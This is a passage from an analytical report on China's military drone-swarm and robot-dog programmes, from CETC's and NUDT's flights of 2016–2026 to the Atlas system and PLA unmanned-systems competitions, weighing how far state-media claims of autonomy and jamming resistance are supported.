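A box around a drone in an image gives its direction, which a defending crew can use to aim a jammer, a gun or a second camera. A drone in a swarm can use the same information to keep its distance from its neighbours. This matters most when jamming cuts the radio links. The simulation by Wu and colleagues counted a drone as lost when it was out of communication range, but drones that could see one another might still hold a formation or avoid a collision. The emergent coordination that Scharre describes depends on this kind of observation.

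The two uses call for different fields of view. A drone of width $W$ at distance $d$ covers about $w=FW/d$ pixels, where $F$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. SI Analytics' detectors began to fail when a drone covered only 10 pixels. Fudan's team worked with images 640 pixels wide. If such an image spans 10 degrees, as it might for a ground camera with a long lens, a drone 35 centimetres across covers 10 pixels at about 130 metres. A drone that has to watch for neighbours on all sides needs a much wider view. If the image spans 90 degrees, a 35-centimetre drone covers 10 pixels at only 11 metres.

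The formula also lets a drone estimate the distance to a neighbour whose size it knows, but when the neighbour spans 10 pixels, a one-pixel error shifts the estimate by about a tenth. Because the drone's own camera is always moving, frame subtraction always needs the alignment step. The 2023 tasks had one target drone per video, whereas a swarm member would have to follow several that look the same and keep track of which is which.

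## Chinese swarm flights and PLA robot competitions

The redeployment method that an NIIDT researcher helped to develop has run only in simulation. Other Chinese organisations have flown real swarms since 2016, mainly China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence electronics company, and NUDT. Nearly all public information about these flights comes from the organisations themselves or state media.

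### CETC's flights from 2016 to 2021

In November 2016 CETC revealed that it had flown 67 small fixed-wing drones together, in partnership with Tsinghua University and the company Posong Technology. *Swarms at War*, a 2017 Jamestown Foundation article by the analyst Elsa Kania, describes the drones as communicating over a network with no centre. Such a network is harder to disable, but it can still carry orders from a single planner, so its use doesn't show where the decisions were made. Media reports at the time also included a computer animation of the swarm hunting down and destroying a missile launcher.

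In June 2017, CETC announced a flight of 119 drones. They took off from catapults and flew in formation, according to China Daily's *China launches record-breaking drone swarm*, which gave the previous record as 67. The War Zone's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones* adds that smaller groups broke away from the formation to complete separate objectives.

CETC's June 2017 flight of 119 drones is better compared with the 103 Perdix drones that the United States flew in October 2016 than with CETC's own earlier flight of 67. It exceeded the American total by 16 drones and CETC's previous total by 52. Kania thought that China seemed to be deliberately following high-profile American tests with larger ones, though she found it hard to compare how sophisticated the two countries' swarms were.

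CETC next increased its swarm size, to 200 drones, in November 2017, according to Tate's article for the defence publisher Janes, *China likely to deploy new multiple UAV launcher in near future*. The company announced that flight in May 2018, then worked on launching the drones from vehicles. Footage from October 2020 showed an armoured truck with 48 launch tubes, and helicopters releasing drones in flight. The drones formed a small swarm, made a simulated attack on a mock target and sent pictures back to an operator. The Chinese magazine *Ordnance Technology* expected the truck to enter PLA service soon. In 2025, Stewart and Chen still saw no public evidence of a fully operational swarm.

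In May 2021 the state broadcaster CCTV reported another CETC test, of a system that could launch up to 200 fixed-wing drones. Wang Mingliang, an air force professor, told CCTV that the test was a very important step towards a "true swarm", according to *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the US research organisation CNA. Wang evidently didn't think the PLA had one yet. The same year, a Chinese shipbuilding journal wrote that China's earlier research had focused mainly on large formations and how to control them, while the United States had moved on to swarms designed for combat missions.

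### The Atlas system

CETC's current swarm system, Atlas, consists of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. CCTV first showed it working from start to finish on 25 March 2026. The launch vehicle, Swarm-2, had appeared at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. According to CCTV+'s *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), Swarm-2 carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds. Operators can change the launch order to suit the mission, for example by sending jamming drones ahead of attack drones.

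At that rate a full load takes about 2 minutes 20 seconds to launch. CCTV+ gives no speed for the drones, but at 100 km/h the first would be almost 4 km away when the last took off. The early drones therefore have to circle or slow down while the formation assembles.

In the demonstration, the system picked out a command vehicle from three similar-looking targets on a test range, and a drone flew into it. CCTV+ describes the identification before the launch of the attacking drones, so drones already in the air may have found the target, but CCTV+ does not explain how it was found. CCTV+ describes only one trial, and a system that guessed would have been right one time in three, so the result is weak evidence that the system can recognize a command vehicle.

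CCTV+ also reports that a single operator can control up to 96 drones, the full load of two launch vehicles. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational* (2026) repeats this, but elsewhere gives 96 as the limit for one command vehicle, citing Global Times. A command vehicle could hold several people, so controlling 96 drones may take more than one operator.

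### NUDT's flights

NUDT started with far fewer aircraft. In December 2017, two months after a smaller test, it flew about two dozen small fixed-wing drones on a simulated reconnaissance mission. The drones handled some parts of the flight autonomously, but The War Zone, relying on a blog's account of an official PLA publication, could not say which parts. Shen Lincheng, the professor in charge, said his team had prepared for nine months and sometimes made a hundred test flights in a day.

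The PLA anniversary documentary that introduced the AMS helmet and glove in 2023 also presented NUDT's "self-repairing" swarm. The swarm's software had been trained in millions of simulations and hundreds of real flights. In an undated test, dozens of drones lost their communication and navigation links with the ground station one by one, then recovered them with help from others in the swarm. Global Times reported that the drones then planned their own routes, searched a wide area and guided loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to attack) to a target. The aircraft were of different kinds, including one that takes off vertically.

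This is a more demanding test than flying in formation, but when drones lose contact "one by one", neighbours that are still connected can relay messages to them. Relaying stops working when a jammer cuts off the whole swarm at once. Global Times does not report how strong the interference was or how many drones were out of contact at the same time.

On 20 January 2026, CCTV claimed that one soldier could control more than 200 of NUDT's drones. According to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), the broadcast described fixed-wing drones "launched simultaneously from multiple vehicles". The drones could switch between reconnaissance, distraction and attack. In a test with electromagnetic interference, they could still plan their flight paths and search an area. The footage showed researchers watching the status of several drones on a screen. CCTV said that a single person *can* control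 200 drones, which does not establish that one person did so in a particular flight.

The 2026 broadcast could describe a larger version of the 2023 swarm, or partly reuse the earlier tests. The same researcher, Xiang Xiaojia, explained both swarms in very similar terms, saying that each drone carries an intelligent algorithm and that the drones form a powerful collective by networking.

The launch vehicle in the 2026 broadcast, Swarm I, holds 48 drones, according to 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong drone swarm*, so a swarm of more than 200 would need at least five vehicles. CETC's 2020 truck also had 48 tubes, and CETC's logo is on the Swarm-2. NUDT therefore quite possibly supplied the software for a vehicle that CETC built. In that case, the two sets of reports overlap and are not evidence of two separate Chinese programmes that each reached 200 drones.

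### Robot dog teams

In March 2026 CCTV also showed teams of armed four-legged robots in simulated street fighting. Gizmochina's *China unveils advanced robotic wolf packs built for urban warfare* (2026) names the China Ordnance Automation Research Institute as the developer. Asia News Network's *China's robotic wolves add more teeth to modern combat* (2026), a China Daily article, credits the Mianyang-based Automation Research Institute of China North Industries Group (Norinco), the country's largest maker of land weapons. These are almost certainly two names for the same institute, which began research on such robots in 2020 and has no reported connection with NIIDT.

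The robots come in three models, for attack, reconnaissance and carrying supplies. Each can carry 25 kg, climb 30 cm steps and run for at least two hours on a battery. CGTN's *China's machine 'wolf pack' unveiled for urban combat* (2026) gives a top speed of 15 km/h and says the robots share information as they move, make maps and coordinate with drones. They can find their own way around obstacles, but a robot that has locked on to a target waits for a person's permission to fire.

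One soldier can direct the group by voice, with a glove or with a control stick on a rifle, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military reveals drone wolf pack capable of swarm operations*. The AMS system also uses a glove, but that does not mean the two systems have the same developer.

### The cases side by side

In the last column, "none" means that no outside observer is known to have published a confirmation. The words after it give the source of the claim.

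| Organisation | Date | Number | Type | What the machines reportedly did themselves | Jamming | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CETC | Nov 2016 | 67 | Fixed-wing | Exchanged data and coordinated without a central node | Not reported | None; company |
| CETC | June 2017 | 119 | Fixed-wing | Unclear; flew in formation and split into groups | Not reported | None; company |
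| CETC | Nov 2017 | 200 | Small drones | Not reported | Not reported | None; company |
| NUDT | Dec 2017 | About 24 | Fixed-wing | Unspecified parts of a reconnaissance flight | Not reported | None; PLA publication |
| CETC | Oct 2020 | Not given; truck holds 48 | Fixed-wing | Unclear; formed a small swarm | Not reported | None; company footage |
| NUDT | Shown Aug 2023 | Dozens | Mixed fixed-wing | Restored links, planned routes, searched | Tested | None; state documentary |
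| NUDT | Shown Jan 2026 | Over 200 claimed | Fixed-wing | Divided up roles, planned routes | Tested | None; state television |
| CETC (Atlas) | Shown Mar 2026 | Up to 96 claimed | Fixed-wing | Identified a target, kept formation | Said to work with no signal | None; state television |
| Norinco | Shown Mar 2026 | Not given | Robot dogs | Made maps, planned routes | Not reported | None; developer and state media |
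| Beihang and NIIDT | 2023 | 42, simulated | Simulated drones | Shared software chose each move | Lost contact counted as destroyed | Not applicable |

NIIDT's work appears only in the last row, where NIIDT is a junior partner. Ditter quotes a 2022 article in a Chinese ordnance journal that lists AMS first among organisations doing swarm research, but the quotation does not name an institute within AMS.

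### What a count leaves out

In early 2017 a private company, rather than any of these organisations, flew the largest formation in Kania's article, 1,000 drones at an airshow in Guangzhou. Kania could not tell how sophisticated the formation was. If the drones followed a script, as in a light show, adding drones would have required more careful timing but no more decision-making by the drones.

The number of drones per operator has the same weakness. One person can't steer 96 drones by hand, so software must do most of the steering. That software could be algorithms that divide up tasks in flight, but it could just as easily be a fixed script, like the ones that let one person start a drone light show.

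CETC's record also shows that the number of drones is a poor measure of a swarm's abilities. Swarms of 200 were reported in 2017, in 2021 and, for NUDT, in 2026. Over those years, the claimed abilities changed from flying in formation to finding targets, dividing up roles and coping with jamming. If the later claims are true, the swarms improved a great deal without getting larger.

In 2024, a team led by a PLA engineer simulated a drone blockade of an island roughly the shape of Taiwan. Ditter reports that beyond a certain size and variety, larger or better-equipped formations "did not necessarily yield better results."

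CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute made a similar point in September 2026, writing that flying hundreds of drones together impresses people but does not make a swarm effective in combat. It would instead judge a swarm by its ability to survive, sense its surroundings, plan, carry out the mission and learn, as Liang (2026) summarises in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. The institute considered China strong in swarms of identical drones but admitted gaps in keeping mixed groups working under jamming, spotting small targets against a cluttered background and adapting tactics to an opponent. It also complained of duplicated projects and too much attention to hype.

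A company has good reason to praise its own products, so its admissions are more informative than its praise. Liang's summary includes no measurements of the five abilities, but the simulation by Beihang and NIIDT measured survival as the share of coverage the swarm recovered after its losses. A comparable figure from a real flight would be more useful than another record for the number of drones flown.

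### Why some analysts take the claims seriously

Analysts who credit the Chinese claims mostly point to developments around the flights. In 2020, NUDT researchers wrote that the use of swarms in island landings was still theoretical. Ditter notes that in July 2021 CCTV showed an amphibious brigade using a swarm of small rotary drones to scout ahead of a practice landing. According to a later Chinese article, some of those drones had also jammed or attacked. Ditter concludes that the PLA may be moving from theory to experiments. The CCTV footage is useful evidence because it showed the drones with a combat unit, although CCTV did not say how many there were.

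The PLA earlier held one-off drone warfare exercises but has now added drone warfare to its annual training requirements, which Morris and colleagues consider the most significant development. The PLA would be unlikely to do this for propaganda alone. However, the drone requirement covers drones of every kind, so a unit can meet it with aircraft that do not cooperate with one another.

Hosford (2026), in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, an article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, suggests that the civilian market also adds some credibility to CETC's claim that one person can control 96 drones, and to its engineers' statement that the drones can finish a mission with no signal. He discusses a small Chinese company that advertises a target-recognition module for quadcopters, and notes that Chinese civilian firms claim advances in autonomous control and swarming. The parts do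 seem to be available, but the civilian claims are also mostly advertising, and a module that lets one drone recognise a target does not keep 96 drones from attacking the same one.

Army Recognition's analyst considered the Atlas footage more meaningful than an airshow display because it linked reconnaissance, launch and strike in one sequence. That is fair, since faults often appear in the handover between stages. But editing can hide those faults, and the analysis relies on Chinese state media throughout.

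It is reasonable to accept that the flights took place and that CETC can launch dozens of drones from a truck. The claims about independent decisions and resistance to jamming are plausible but need better evidence.

### The PLA's competitions

A competition could supply such evidence, because every team faces the same course and a developer can't leave out a failed attempt. The PLA has held competitions for unmanned ground vehicles under the name 跨越险阻, which appears in English reports as "Crossing Obstacles" or "Conquer Obstacle".

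The PLA Army's Equipment Department sponsored the 2016 contest, which ended in Beijing on 18 October. Army Recognition's *Chinese army to organize Unmanned Ground System Challenge Conquer Obstacle 2016* (2016) reports 73 teams from 44 military and civilian universities, institutions and companies. Its photograph shows a "non-biomimetic" machine crossing rough ground, which suggests the organisers distinguished vehicles on wheels or tracks from robots that walk like animals.

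The 2018 contest ran from 12 to 23 September at a training ground in Changping, a district of Beijing. It drew 136 teams from 61 organisations, according to *China holds UGV competition with focus on autonomy, mobility* (2018), which cites the defence ministry. The organisations were 26 private companies, 14 military colleges, 11 research institutes and 10 state-owned companies. The number of teams had almost doubled in two years, while organisations had increased by about two-fifths, so much of the growth came from organisations that entered several teams.

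These figures show wide interest in military ground robots, but they don't measure how well the robots performed. Scoring rules, rankings and accounts of later editions are hard to find in English. A win is evidence of autonomy only if the rules forbade or penalised remote driving, because a vehicle driven remotely by a skilled operator might cross a ditch faster than one that has to find its own way.

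The PLA Air Force's drone swarm contest, 无人争锋, is closer to NIIDT's published research, but reliable English accounts of its dates, tasks, entrants and winners are even scarcer. Searches for the contest can also turn up the CCTV documentary series that featured the robot dogs, because the series' English title, *Unmanned Competition*, would be an equally good translation of the contest's name.

NIIDT is not known to have organised or entered either contest. Its Unmanned Systems Research Center was set up in early 2018, too late for the 2016 ground challenge. It could have been one of the 11 research institutes in the 2018 contest, but so could many others. The institute's only confirmed role in a competition was helping to set the task for the 2023 Anti-UAV challenge.
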